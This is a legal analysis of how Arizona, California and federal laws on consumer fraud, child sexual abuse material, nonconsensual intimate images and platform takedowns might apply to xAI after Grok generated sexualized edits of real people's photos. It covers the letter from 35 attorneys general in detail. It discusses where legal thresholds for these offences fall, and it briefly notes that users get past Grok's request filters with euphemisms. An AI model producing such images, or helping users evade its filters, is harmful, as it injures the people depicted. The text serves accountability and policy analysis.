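Disgorgement under the Act covers "profits, gain, gross receipts or other benefit". Including gross receipts is useful against AI companies, which may take in a lot of money but often spend more than they earn. The state would need to work out how much of Grok's revenue came from the unlawful practice rather than from people who subscribed to write code or ask about the news. User growth might count as another "benefit", but its value would be hard to estimate. Any money xAI had to disgorge would go into a state fund for consumers.

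Courts can even ban a violator from a particular trade. That remedy seems designed more for dishonest contractors than for a company with hundreds of millions of users, and an Arizona judge seems very unlikely to use it here.

Under the Arizona Legislature's *44-1531. Violations; civil penalties*, a court can separately impose civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is "willful" if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was of the prohibited kind, which is broader than the everyday meaning of the word.

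That standard could make the warnings of 2025 important. Mayes could argue that, after the report about Taylor Swift and the consumer groups' letter in August, any competent company would have seen the danger before expanding image editing in the fall. But the definition concerns the company's own conduct, so xAI might accept that it should have foreseen customers' misuse and still deny that it should have known its own advertising or design was deceptive or unfair. This defense is weaker for anything xAI did after January 15, when it knew that two states were investigating.

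The total would depend heavily on what counts as one violation, which the penalty section does not define. If 5,000 Arizonans had bought subscriptions after reading the same misleading claim, the maximum would be $50 million if the court counted each purchase, but $10,000 if it counted the claim once. Counting pictures would produce a far larger total, but a picture is not itself a sale or an advertisement, so the state would have to explain why each one was a separate breach of this law.

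### The OpenAI suit as a model

Mayes sued the AI company OpenAI under the state's consumer-fraud law on October 14, 2026, when Arizona and seven other states filed separate suits against it in state courts. Arizona alleges that OpenAI led people to believe its chatbot was safer than it was, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI*.

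The suit combines that accusation with claims about risks to minors (Filips, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, 2026). One allegation is that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

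OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It said the version for teenagers has safeguards to reduce exposure to content such as self-harm, violence and explicit sexual material. Such assurances can help a company show that it took care, and they also give the state specific claims to compare with how the product behaves.

Mayes would have fewer such assurances to cite against xAI, because the company marketed Grok partly as a chatbot that would fulfill requests that other chatbots refused. A complaint modeled on the OpenAI suit would have to rely on xAI's terms of service and its later statements about safeguards. A complaint based on unfairness would focus more on what the product did and less on what customers believed.

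The two cases would also differ in who was hurt. The teenagers in the OpenAI suit are ChatGPT users, so they fit easily into a law about consumers, whereas Grok's clearest victims are people in photographs, who may never have used it. Children's access to Grok more closely resembles the OpenAI case. Mayes could argue that xAI exposed young users to sexual content by relying on a flimsy age check, which consumer groups criticized in August 2025. That would be a more conventional consumer case, though it would leave out most of what made Grok notorious.

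A case over Grok would be easier to prove than one over ChatGPT in one respect, because many of Grok's pictures appeared in public threads directly below the requests for them, and researchers saved thousands before they disappeared. To prove what ChatGPT tells teenagers, the state needs private conversations, and OpenAI can dispute how typical those are.

ChatGPT also has both free and paying users, so OpenAI may raise the question of whether a free chatbot involves a "sale" before xAI has to. A decision by an Arizona appeals court would bind the trial judge in a later Grok case, unlike a ruling by another trial judge.

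## Arizona's laws on intimate images and child sexual abuse material

The Consumer Fraud Act covers sales and advertising. Arizona's laws on sexual images, most of them criminal, do not depend on whether anyone paid for Grok. Legislators extended these laws to AI-generated images in 2024 and 2025, and the changes were in force before the surge on X began.

### What each law prohibits

The heaviest penalties are for sexual exploitation of a minor. The Arizona State Legislature's *13-3553. Sexual exploitation of a minor* makes it a crime to knowingly possess, duplicate, exhibit, distribute or electronically transmit an image in which a minor is engaged in "exploitive exhibition or other sexual conduct". This is a class 2 felony, the second most serious class of crime in Arizona.

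HB 2678, a 2025 law, expanded the definition of a minor. The old definition covered a person who was under 18 when someone created, adapted or modified the image, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2678*. That arguably already included altered photos of real children, but not pictures of invented children. The current definition, in the Arizona State Legislature's *13-3551. Definitions*, adds any picture "indistinguishable from an actual minor", meaning that a viewer would reasonably conclude that it shows a real minor. It also makes clear that images created or modified with AI count. The Constitution limits bans on pictures of invented children, but those limits matter less for Grok's edits of real children's photos.

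The Arizona State Legislature's *House Bill 2678* (2025) sets a prison term of 10 to 24 years for an adult with no relevant earlier conviction if the child is under 15 or looks like a real child under 15. Terms for separate counts run one after another.

Arizona's main law on NCII is *13-1425. Unlawful disclosure of images depicting states of nudity*. Under this law, it is a crime to intentionally disclose an image of an identifiable person who is nude or engaged in certain sexual activities, if the aim is to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce that person. Serious emotional distress counts as harm.

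The section used to require, in every case, that the person in the image had a reasonable expectation of privacy. That requirement suits leaked private photos better than fakes, because a fake may put a woman's face from a photo she posted publicly onto an invented body. The Arizona State Legislature's *Senate Bill 1462* (2025) removed the requirement for realistic fabricated images, unless the person depicted made or altered the image.

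Posting a genuine nude image online is a class 4 felony in Arizona, but disclosing a fake one is a class 1 misdemeanor, with a maximum of six months in jail. A fake posted online fits the wording of both offenses. The legislative history supports treating it as the lesser offense, because the House reduced the proposed penalty for fakes from a felony to a misdemeanor, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1462*.

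Another 2025 law, the Arizona State Legislature's *Senate Bill 1295* (2025), makes it a class 5 felony to use a computer-generated voice recording, image or video of another person to deceive someone and gain a benefit. The usual prison sentence for a first offense is a year and a half. MultiState's *Arizona AI Policy Overview* incorrectly says that the law also covers harassment. The House removed "intent to harass" before the bill passed, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1295*.

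HB 2394, a 2024 civil law, lets people sue over fakes of themselves. The Arizona State Legislature's *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person* gives any Arizona citizen two years to bring a case after learning of a "digital impersonation", and a parent can sue for a child. The fake must be convincing enough for reasonable viewers to believe it is authentic, and its maker must have intended them to believe that.

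The usual remedy is only a declaration by the court, though a judge must rule on an urgent request within two working days. To get damages or an injunction, the plaintiff must show much more:

- The picture shows a sexual act or unclothed breasts, buttocks or genitals, appeals to prurient (lewd) interests and offends local community standards.
- She was not a public figure.
- The publisher knew that the picture was fake when publishing it, or failed to take corrective action within 21 days of finding out.

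She needs "clear and convincing" evidence of all this, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

### Three pictures under these laws

Suppose a man in Arizona asks Grok to edit three photos he found on X because he wants to humiliate the people in them. Grok puts one woman in a bikini, makes another appear nude, and changes a photo of a 14-year-old girl to show her in a sexual pose. It posts all three realistic images in public threads.

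| Law | Woman in a bikini | Woman made to appear nude | Girl in a sexual pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual exploitation of a minor, as amended by HB 2678 | No, she is an adult | No, she is an adult | Only if the picture shows certain parts of the body or listed sexual acts |
| § 13-1425, as amended by SB 1462 | No, she is not nude | Yes, as a misdemeanor | Only if it shows nudity or a sexual act |
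| SB 1295 | Only if he uses it to deceive someone for gain | Same | Same |
| HB 2394 | A declaration at most, if it passes as authentic | Possibly damages, if it passes as authentic | A parent can sue, but damages require nudity or a sexual act |

The bikini picture falls outside § 13-1425 because that statute takes its definition of nudity from a county zoning law. To regulate strip clubs and similar businesses, the Arizona State Legislature's *11-811. Zoning ordinance* defines nudity as the appearance of the anus, the genitals or the female breast below the top of the areola. An ordinary bikini covers enough that its wearer is not nude under this definition. The zoning law has a second definition for clothing that is not opaque, but § 13-1425 doesn't adopt it.

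That omission matters for Grok because some of its pictures showed women wearing only transparent tape. A prosecutor could argue that a nipple visible through the tape still "appears". The defense would reply that legislators had a clause about see-through clothing available and left it out.

The nude picture is the clearest case under § 13-1425, although the prosecutor would have to prove what the man intended. He might say it was a joke, but his other posts in the thread could well show otherwise.

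HB 2394 is of limited use to either woman because the man's request appears directly above the picture. Most people who see the picture therefore know that Grok made it, and he can say that he never meant to fool anyone. The public thread weakens her lawsuit even though it adds to her humiliation. She would have a much better claim if he reposted the picture elsewhere without the request.

A sexual pose alone does not make the picture of the girl CSAM under Arizona law. The picture must show "exploitive exhibition", which means showing the genitals or the pubic or rectal area for the viewer's sexual stimulation, or "sexual conduct", which means one of several listed acts. If she is clothed, even in underwear, the picture is probably not CSAM. If the edit exposes those parts of her body, the man faces at least ten years in prison. A picture that exposes only her breasts might be just a misdemeanor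 under § 13-1425.

The National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* says the roughly 23,000 images of children in the best-known estimate "constituted" CSAM. That is too broad under Arizona law, because the estimate also includes images of children in swimwear.

### Whether xAI could be the offender

Legislators wrote these laws with individuals in mind. When HB 2678 became law, its sponsor, Representative Julie Willoughby, said that "predators" were using AI to avoid prosecution, according to Gila Valley Central's *Arizona Law Closes Exploitation Loophole, Criminalizes AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images*. But with Grok, a user requests the image and xAI's software makes and publishes it, so different parties can carry out different parts of the crime.

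Under § 13-1425, the man in the example had the intent to harm. He could argue that he disclosed nothing, because the picture came from Grok's account. A prosecutor would say that the man used Grok as his tool, knowing it would post the result, which seems a strong answer.

xAI is in the opposite position. Its software posted the picture, but the company had no obvious wish to hurt the woman in it. In Arizona criminal law, intending a result means having it as one's objective, so foreseeing that women would suffer is not enough. A prosecutor would need evidence that someone acting for xAI wanted the people in the pictures to be harassed or harmed. A message about attracting users or shocking critics would be embarrassing but would not prove that.

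The same section exempts online services for content "wholly provided by another party". xAI would have trouble relying on this, since the user provided only a photo and a request, and Grok generated the naked body. X Corp. might have a stronger defense because it is a separate company and could argue that the user and xAI provided everything. A court might not accept that argument when both companies have the same owner, particularly where X's own buttons led users to the editing tool.

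To convict xAI of sexual exploitation of a minor, a prosecutor would have to prove that it acted "knowingly", but not that it wanted to harm anyone. That is still harder to prove than the Consumer Fraud Act's "knew or should have known". A company knows things through the people who work for it, and Grok could make and post a picture in seconds without any of them seeing it. Employees may have known in general that Grok sometimes produced CSAM, but it's uncertain whether a court would treat that as knowledge of a particular picture none of them had seen.

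The best case against xAI would therefore involve a particular picture that met the legal definition and that the company kept online after an employee viewed it, perhaps following a complaint. The company's handling of the CSAM that some of its workers say they encountered would matter more than the amount, since reviewing such material in order to remove and report it is lawful and often necessary.

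The law's list of prohibited acts includes filming, photographing and duplicating, but not "generating" or "creating". This gap is probably unimportant, because the list also includes possessing and electronically transmitting an image, and xAI's servers store and transmit what Grok makes.

xAI might also say that the criminal law made Grok difficult to test. Federal law has no exception for researchers who deliberately try to make a model produce CSAM in order to fix it, as the National Association of Attorneys General points out, and Arizona's section on sexual exploitation has none either. This could explain some gaps in xAI's testing on children's photos. It does not explain a failure to check whether Grok would undress adults.

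HB 2394's knowledge requirement is easier to meet because the publisher only has to know that the picture is fake, and xAI would have difficulty denying that it knew this about pictures Grok generated. But a plaintiff would still have to show that xAI intended viewers to believe the picture was authentic, which is hard to prove when the chatbot posted it under Grok's own name.

### Who prosecutes, and the first indictment

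County attorneys handle most felony cases in Arizona, and city prosecutors handle many misdemeanors. Since a fabricated nude is only a misdemeanor, a woman's complaint about one may go to a city prosecutor with little capacity to investigate a global technology company.

Mayes's office prosecutes some CSAM cases itself. *Attorney General Mayes Announces 10 Count Felony Indictment in Sexual Exploitation*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, describes a possession case in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, that the office's staff investigated with help from the local police. So if her investigation of Grok found evidence of crimes involving images of children, her office would have prosecutors with experience in such cases.

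On May 12, 2026, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office announced the county's first case involving AI-made CSAM. A grand jury had indicted a man from Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, on ten counts of sexual exploitation of a minor. Police had acted on a tip from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and allegedly found numerous images, including two in which someone had used AI to put a real child victim's face onto explicit pictures of another "young female", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man indicted for AI child sex abuse material in first case*. He pleaded not guilty, according to Hoodline's *Chandler Man Hit With Arizona's First AI Child Sex Abuse Indictment* (2026).

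Prosecutors charged a Chandler man with ten counts over AI-generated child sexual abuse material, all as dangerous crimes against children, according to the Arizona Daily Independent's *Chandler Man Indicted for AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026). Each count carries a minimum of ten years, and the terms would run consecutively, so convictions on all ten would mean at least 100 years in prison. That is much harsher than the lifetime probation MacDonald-Evoy (2026) reported in *Arizona indicts man for using AI to create child sex abuse images*.

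The case is a limited guide to how HB 2678 would apply to xAI. The man is accused of possessing the images, which is much simpler to prove against someone with files on his own devices than against a company with automated servers. The case may not test the new definition of a minor either, because the two AI images used a real child's face and prosecutors could perhaps have charged him over them under the old law.

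### Age checks and the one-third threshold

Arizona also has an age-verification law, HB 2112, which took effect on September 26, 2025. It requires some websites to verify that visitors are adults, using government identification or another reliable method. Its sponsor, Representative Nick Kupper, said that a 13-year-old who reaches a pornography site is "not going to be stopped by a question", according to the Arizona Capitol Times' *New law requires age verification for adult websites in Arizona* (2025). In August 2025, Grok's website had an age check roughly like the question Kupper described.

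The requirement applies only if more than one-third of the material on a site is "sexual material that is harmful to minors". The Arizona State Legislature's *18-701. Internet pornography* expressly includes social media platforms, but X is very probably below the threshold because it carries so much news, sport and ordinary conversation.

A parent could ask a court to consider only Grok's public images, 65% of which one estimate classified as sexualized, but singling out one account would be hard because the threshold seems to apply to a website's material as a whole. The estimate also included images of women in bikinis, whereas the law requires material to show nudity, sexual touching or sexual acts and to lack serious value for minors.

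Grok's own website is a closer case, because its pictures and videos were more explicit. But people also use it to write code and ask questions, and the law gives no method for comparing a page of text with a video. A court might also have to decide whether pictures shown only to the user who requested them count toward the total.

Even if the law applied, Mayes could not enforce it. Parents whose child gets access can sue for up to $10,000 for each day of violation and up to $250,000 more. Kupper presented this as an advantage because the government would not choose which sites to pursue. The law also would not help a woman in one of the pictures, since it concerns the age of the viewer.

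### The consent bill that Hobbs vetoed

In 2026 Kupper sponsored HB 2133, which would have required companies that publish sexual material online to make uploaders verify that everyone shown was an adult and had given explicit consent. The companies would have had to keep records for seven years and take reasonable steps to block unverified uploads. The attorney general or a person depicted without consent could have sued for $10,000 a day, damages and an injunction, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2133*.

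This would have let Mayes bring a civil claim against a company over nonconsensual images without having to connect them to a sale. The fact sheet also lists no one-third threshold for the consent rules. It is less clear how well those rules would have fitted Grok. They dealt with people who upload sexual material, but a Grok user typically supplies or points to an ordinary photo, and Grok makes the sexual version. A court would have had to decide whether xAI was then the uploader and had to obtain consent itself.

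The bill also had an exception for pictures that a reasonable viewer could clearly tell were digitally manipulated and that were made as parody, comedy, artistic expression or criticism of public matters. It would have added the same exception to § 13-1425. Grok users whose requests were visible above the pictures could have argued that the manipulation was obvious and the picture was a joke, so the exception might have made it harder to prosecute them.

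Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed HB 2133 on June 19, 2026, according to *Arizona HB 2133*, a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult-entertainment industry's trade association. Hobbs said the bill would chill free speech and violate the right to satirize elected officials. Kupper replied that the bill expressly protected satire, and he promised to bring it back next year, according to the Arizona Daily Independent's *Hobbs Vetoes Bill to Stop Child and Revenge Porn Before It Spreads*.

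Both had a point. The exception did cover satire, but a website would have had to judge whether each unverified picture qualified, risking $10,000 a day if it was wrong. A cautious company might have removed them all. Even if a new version became law, it would be very unlikely to apply to pictures from January 2026.

### How Arizona compares with other states

Arizona is one of many states that have extended their CSAM laws to AI. According to a widely used count, 45 states ban AI-made CSAM, but more recent figures measure different things. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 46 states with laws on deepfakes outside political communications as of January 9, 2026. *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026) cites a count showing that only 28 states had banned creating AI-generated CSAM.

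WashU Law's *Explicit Images* reports that many states treat AI images as CSAM. Arizona's law does too, but its list of prohibited acts does not mention creating them, so a researcher could reasonably include Arizona in one count of states and leave it out of another.

In a case against a company, the required intent matters more than the total. Minnesota has banned nudification tools themselves. A North Dakota law depends partly on notice, according to the North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026). It makes publishing a "sexually expressive image" a misdemeanor if the person depicted has already given notice not to, and prosecutors don't have to prove a wish to harm her. If that term covers fabricated pictures, a company that ignored a woman's complaint could be guilty in North Dakota but not under Arizona's § 13-1425.

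## The letter from 35 attorneys general

On January 23, 2026, Mayes and 34 other attorneys general wrote to xAI, asking it to explain how it would stop Grok from making nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and what it would do about the pictures and users already on X. Their states could sign one letter despite having such different laws because a letter does not have to rest on any particular statute.

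### Who signed and who did not

The attorneys general of Connecticut, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Utah led the effort, according to State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*. William Tong of Connecticut and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina are Democrats, while Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania and Derek Brown of Utah are Republicans. Jackson and Brown already ran a joint task force on AI, which had first met the week before, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

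The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026) lists signatories from 31 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the Virgin Islands.

Nineteen states did not sign, including California, Texas and Florida, the three most populous. Georgia, Massachusetts, Missouri and Ohio did not sign either. California was already acting alone. Its cease-and-desist letter had given xAI five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

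Most of the other absent states had Republican attorneys general. Sixteen of the nineteen, including Florida and Missouri, had signed a joint letter about AI to xAI and other companies five months earlier, so they were not opposed to such letters in general. A state that stayed off the letter could still pursue people who misused Grok. Techdirt, a technology news site, reports that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make CSAM, and its example comes from South Carolina, which did not sign.

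### The case against Grok

The attorneys general seem to have relied mainly on news reports. Jackson's office, for example, cited the *New York Times* estimate of sexualized pictures of women. Wisconsin's announcement used unusually careful wording. It said "it is alleged" that Grok made sexual images of children, while Connecticut's announcement stated this as fact.

The attorneys general acknowledged that people can misuse other AI tools. But they wrote that Grok "merits special attention" because there was evidence that it had promoted these images, helped to produce and spread them, and made the process "as easy as the click of a button". According to Kelley Drye, they also pointed to Grok's connection to a social network with a huge number of users. This is probably their best argument, since it describes how the product worked and does not depend on what anyone at xAI intended.

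The attorneys general also argued that xAI's own plans led to the harm. They wrote that the company had deliberately built its text models to hold explicit conversations and its image models to include spicy mode, and had repeatedly used these abilities to sell Grok. In the quotation published by the newspaper company CNHI, they concluded that the ability to make nonconsensual intimate images "appeared to be a feature, not a bug". Several offices changed "appeared" to "appears" in their press releases, which makes it sound as though nothing had improved by late January.

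Spicy mode is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the sexual images that flooded X were made with Grok's image editing. The setting shows that xAI wanted to sell sexual content, but not that it wanted this content to depict people without their consent. The decision to have Grok post its edits in public threads, where the people in the photos and their followers could see them, is better evidence for the accusation.

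Kelley Drye's lawyers conclude that the attorneys general did not accuse xAI of deliberately designing the platform for malicious purposes. That seems a little generous to xAI, given that the attorneys general wrote that Grok "seemed to be actually encouraging this behavior by design". But they hedged with "seemed" and "appeared", and any attorney general who later sues can make a stronger or weaker accusation.

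xAI representatives had met several of the signatories a few days earlier, and Sunday said he was "encouraged by xAI's willingness to meet", according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* (2026). His office accepted that xAI's recent restrictions appeared to have reduced the number of images. But the attorneys general doubted that the restrictions had completely solved the problem, and complained that X had not honored people's requests to take pictures down.

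### What the demands would take

Most of the offices summarized the letter as four demands. Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* (2026) gives the fullest wording. The first demand went well beyond nudity to include nonconsensual images of people "in bikinis, underwear, revealing clothing, or suggestive poses". Arizona's § 13-1425 would not cover an ordinary bikini picture, so Mayes was asking xAI for more than that statute requires.

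Stopping production is the hardest of the four. xAI can screen the user's request, the photo and the finished picture, and refuse if any of them fails. Each filter will miss something. For example, users invent euphemisms, and a request that sounds innocent can produce a revealing picture. Retraining the model to be bad at sexual images would be harder to get around, but it would conflict with xAI's decision to offer them.

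Several of the offices wanted Grok to be "no longer capable" of making nonconsensual intimate images. Taken literally, that is probably impossible for any general image editor. A very low failure rate is a more realistic goal, but the attorneys general did not suggest one.

Grok also cannot verify consent, because it cannot determine whether the woman in a photo is the user, a friend who agreed to the edit, or a stranger. The safest rule is to refuse every revealing edit of a real person, but that would also stop people from editing their own beach photos.

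Outsiders can test the filters with photos of adults who have agreed to take part. They would need to try the same requests in Grok's replies on X, through the "edit image" button, in the app and on the website, and repeat the test after each update. They would also need a paid account, because the attorneys general insisted that the safeguards do more than put the feature behind a paywall. Outsiders cannot legally try to make CSAM, so for images of children they have to rely on samples of what Grok posts publicly or on whatever xAI shows investigators.

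To remove the existing pictures, xAI would first have to find them. If it kept a record of everything Grok posted, it could run a classifier over that record and have people review the uncertain cases. It would then have to delete the image files as well as the posts. To find reposts, X could compare new uploads with a digital fingerprint of each removed picture. Some kinds of fingerprint still match after a user crops or resizes the image. None of this would remove copies on other companies' sites.

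Researchers who saved links in January can check which still work, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did with the images of children it had found. They can't see whether xAI kept copies on its servers. The company should keep some records out of public view, because investigators and courts may need them as evidence.

The third demand was to suspend the users responsible and report them to the authorities. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* limits this to users who made illegal content. That version seems more workable, because a request for a bikini edit may be cruel without being a crime. The companies can link each request on X to an account, although someone with a throwaway account can open another.

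Reports of CSAM go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes them to the police. Its staff need the picture and enough information to identify and locate the person who made it. Outsiders can judge whether xAI is meeting this demand partly by the number of reports it sends, but the quality of the reports matters more. NCII of adults has no equivalent national system, so xAI would have to choose among thousands of police departments, many of which would not know how to handle a report.

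The fourth demand was control over edits. At a minimum, the attorneys general wanted users to be able to stop the @Grok account from replying to their posts or editing their pictures at someone else's request. This is the easiest demand to implement and test. X would add a setting to each account that Grok would check before answering, and two people with test accounts could find out in minutes whether it works.

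Such a setting could meet the demand and still leave large gaps. A harasser can save the photo and upload it to Grok's app, unless xAI also recognizes protected photos there. People without X accounts would have no setting to change. If editing stays on by default, most users will probably never turn it off, including many who don't know the setting exists.

### What the letter could do without legal force

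xAI could have ignored the letter without breaking any law. Kelley Drye describes the attorneys general as using their "power of the pen and press", and notes that most of the signatories had not announced a formal investigation. Arizona was an exception.

The letter matters legally mainly as notice, which could help a state such as Arizona prove that later violations were willful. After January 23, xAI could hardly deny knowing that 35 attorneys general thought Grok's outputs might break state and federal law. The letter is not evidence of what the company knew during the worst of the surge, which was over by then.

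The letter also put the signatories' shared position on record. xAI could not easily satisfy Utah and Connecticut with different promises, and it could not dismiss the complaint as one party's campaign. None of the signatories promised to sue, though. Tong came closest when he said in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Demands Action from xAI* (2026) that the group was "prepared to pursue all available legal remedies" if the abuse continued. Two of the signatories, Virginia and Oregon, sued ten months later, as Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported.

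The letter could also help xAI. If a state later claims that xAI did nothing, the company's lawyers can quote the remarks about fewer images and xAI's willingness to meet. But those remarks only concern what the company did after the scandal broke.

The National Association of Attorneys General had already sent a letter to xAI, Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity AI on August 25, 2025, on behalf of 44 attorneys general. That letter was about chatbots that held sexually suggestive or manipulative conversations with children, and it proposed no specific enforcement. Of the 35 offices that signed the January letter, 28 had also joined the August one, including Arizona's.

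In December 2025, Letitia James of New York and 41 other attorneys general sent a letter urging large technology companies to add safeguards to their chatbots for children and vulnerable people. Caribbean Life dates the letter to 2023, apparently by mistake.

Neither letter was mainly about altering photos of real people. Jackson had raised the issue of fake intimate images in 2025, but with search engines, banks and payment platforms, not with xAI. The consumer groups' letter of August 14 is therefore better evidence that xAI had warning before December than anything the attorneys general had sent.

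Eight US senators also wrote to X and other AI companies on January 13, 2026, to ask about nonconsensual "bikini" and "non-nude" images, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026).

### Whether xAI answered

xAI does not seem to have published a reply. It may have answered the attorneys general privately, as companies often do, and some of the discussion may have continued in meetings. What the company has said and done since then gives a partial answer.

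On production, it said in November that it had designed Grok's protections to reject requests for "explicit images of minors or real people" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). This goal is narrower than the one the attorneys general set, because a picture of a woman in a bikini or a suggestive pose need not be "explicit". The statement also describes what the protections are meant to do, not how often they fail.

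The company has acted most against individual users, which fits its view that they are to blame. In July 2026 it sued a user it accused of making CSAM with Grok. Some of the arrests Techdirt mentions followed reports from X to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

But Dupré also reports that, according to the center, xAI almost always leaves out key information, which makes more than 90% of its reports useless. If that is right, xAI is filing the reports demanded of it, but most of them don't serve their purpose. xAI already has the account records, so better reports would take fairly little effort, and it is hard to see a good excuse for the omissions.

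There is less evidence about the removal of old pictures. xAI could settle much of the doubt by publishing how many it found, how many it deleted and how it searched. Without this information, a missing picture might mean that X removed it, the user deleted it, or the whole account is gone.

### The Take It Down Act

The attorneys general reminded xAI that federal law would soon require it to honor removal requests. President Trump had signed that law, the Take It Down Act, in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime for individuals to publish NCII. It also requires platforms to remove NCII on request, and gave them a year to prepare.

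The removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026, and requires platforms to offer a clear way to request an image's removal. Once a platform receives a valid request from the person depicted, it has 48 hours to remove the image and any identical copies it knows about, according to an announcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, enforces this part of the Act, and Mayes and the other attorneys general cannot enforce it.

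Each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088. ComplexDiscovery (2026), a legal-technology publication, notes that the total can grow with the number of violations. If X ignored 1,000 valid requests and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum would be about $53 million.

The Act covers fabricated images as well as genuine ones, so it applies to much of the worst material that Grok posted on X. But it would not have prevented the January surge, because a platform has no duty to act until someone complains, and a victim can't complain about a picture she never sees. If another user asks Grok for a slightly different edit of the same photo, the result is not an identical copy, so the victim may have to send a new request.

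The Act is also limited to nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary bikini edit. In that respect, the attorneys general asked for more in their January letter than federal law requires.

It is less clear whether the removal duty applies to Grok's own app and website. A "covered platform" is one that provides a forum for user-generated content, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). X obviously qualifies. An app that shows a picture only to the person who asked for it does not look much like a forum, although Grok's share links may make it more like one.

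The FTC seems to read the Act broadly. It has warned 12 companies that offer nudification tools because they appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. If courts accept that interpretation, xAI would have trouble arguing that the Act doesn't apply beyond X.

In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also wrote to X and 14 other companies, including Meta, TikTok and Reddit, to remind them of the FTC's requirements and the penalties. By early December 2026, the agency did not appear to have brought a case against X under the Act.

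Enforcement of the criminal part of the Take It Down Act has moved faster. In September, a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison for crimes involving real and AI-generated explicit images and threats of violence against many victims. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, describes it as the first sentencing under the Act.

A case against a platform needs different evidence, mainly dated requests that the platform failed to honor in time. Victims can supply this through a complaint site that the FTC opened in May. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, gives instructions for people whose 48 hours have passed without a response. The agency's guidance for businesses (FTC, 2026) also advises platforms to give each request a tracking number. A woman in Arizona could use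 that number to show when she asked X to remove a picture, and Mayes could use the same record if X had told its users that it answers these requests on time.

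## California's cease-and-desist letter and xAI's safeguards

Only the FTC can enforce the federal removal duty, so state attorneys general have to rely on their own states' laws. In January, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told xAI which state laws were at issue and gave it five days to respond.

### The investigation and the letter

Bonta opened his investigation on January 14, 2026, to determine "whether and how xAI violated the law", according to Engadget's *California is investigating Grok over AI-generated CSAM and nonconsensual deepfakes*. Governor Gavin Newsom called for an investigation the same day.

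Two days later, Bonta sent xAI the cease-and-desist letter. He demanded that the company stop making or publishing sexually explicit fakes of minors or of people who had not consented, and stop helping others to do so. He also demanded that it stop making, or helping to make, any image of a real or apparent minor engaged in sexual conduct, even if simulated. He gave xAI five days to confirm what steps it was taking.

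California Attorney General Bonta stated that the listed actions violate California law, but was more cautious about whether xAI had committed them. He called the material "potentially illegal", and his office wrote that xAI "appears to be facilitating" its production.

Mayes, by contrast, had cited no statute when she announced Arizona's investigation on January 15. Citing specific laws, as California did, makes it harder for xAI to claim later that it didn't know which rules were at issue. It also lets the company's lawyers respond to each law, while Mayes's announcement gave them little to dispute.

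Bonta asked for less than the 35 attorneys general did a week later. They objected to nonconsensual pictures of people in bikinis, but his demands cover only sexually explicit material and sexual images of minors. The announcement cites the finding that more than half of a sample of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing, but many of those images probably fall outside the demands.

### The laws Bonta cited

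Civil Code § 1708.86 is the closest fit. It lets people sue over fabricated images that show them, without their consent, nude or engaged in sexual conduct. An amendment that took effect on January 1, 2026, extended liability to anyone who knowingly facilitates, or recklessly aids or abets, the making and sharing of such images. The amendment also lets public prosecutors, including the attorney general, sue for civil penalties, whereas enforcement previously depended on the people depicted.

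The state can sue under this section without showing that xAI intended to harm anyone. Showing that intent would be the main obstacle under Arizona's § 13-1425. Someone who makes and discloses an image is liable if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person in it did not consent. xAI has no process for checking consent, so it would struggle to argue that it reasonably assumed consent when users were asking Grok to undress strangers.

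The amendment took effect in the middle of the surge. The older, narrower version probably applies to images from the last days of December, so the date of each image could matter a good deal.

California's CSAM laws, Penal Code § 311 and the sections that follow, have since 2025 covered digitally altered and AI-generated images that appear to show a minor engaging in or simulating sexual conduct. They expressly apply to people who produce such images in order to distribute them, whereas Arizona's list of prohibited acts does not mention creating them. But prosecutors generally have to prove knowledge, which is as difficult with an automated system in California as in Arizona. A picture of a child in a bikini may also fall outside the definition of sexual conduct.

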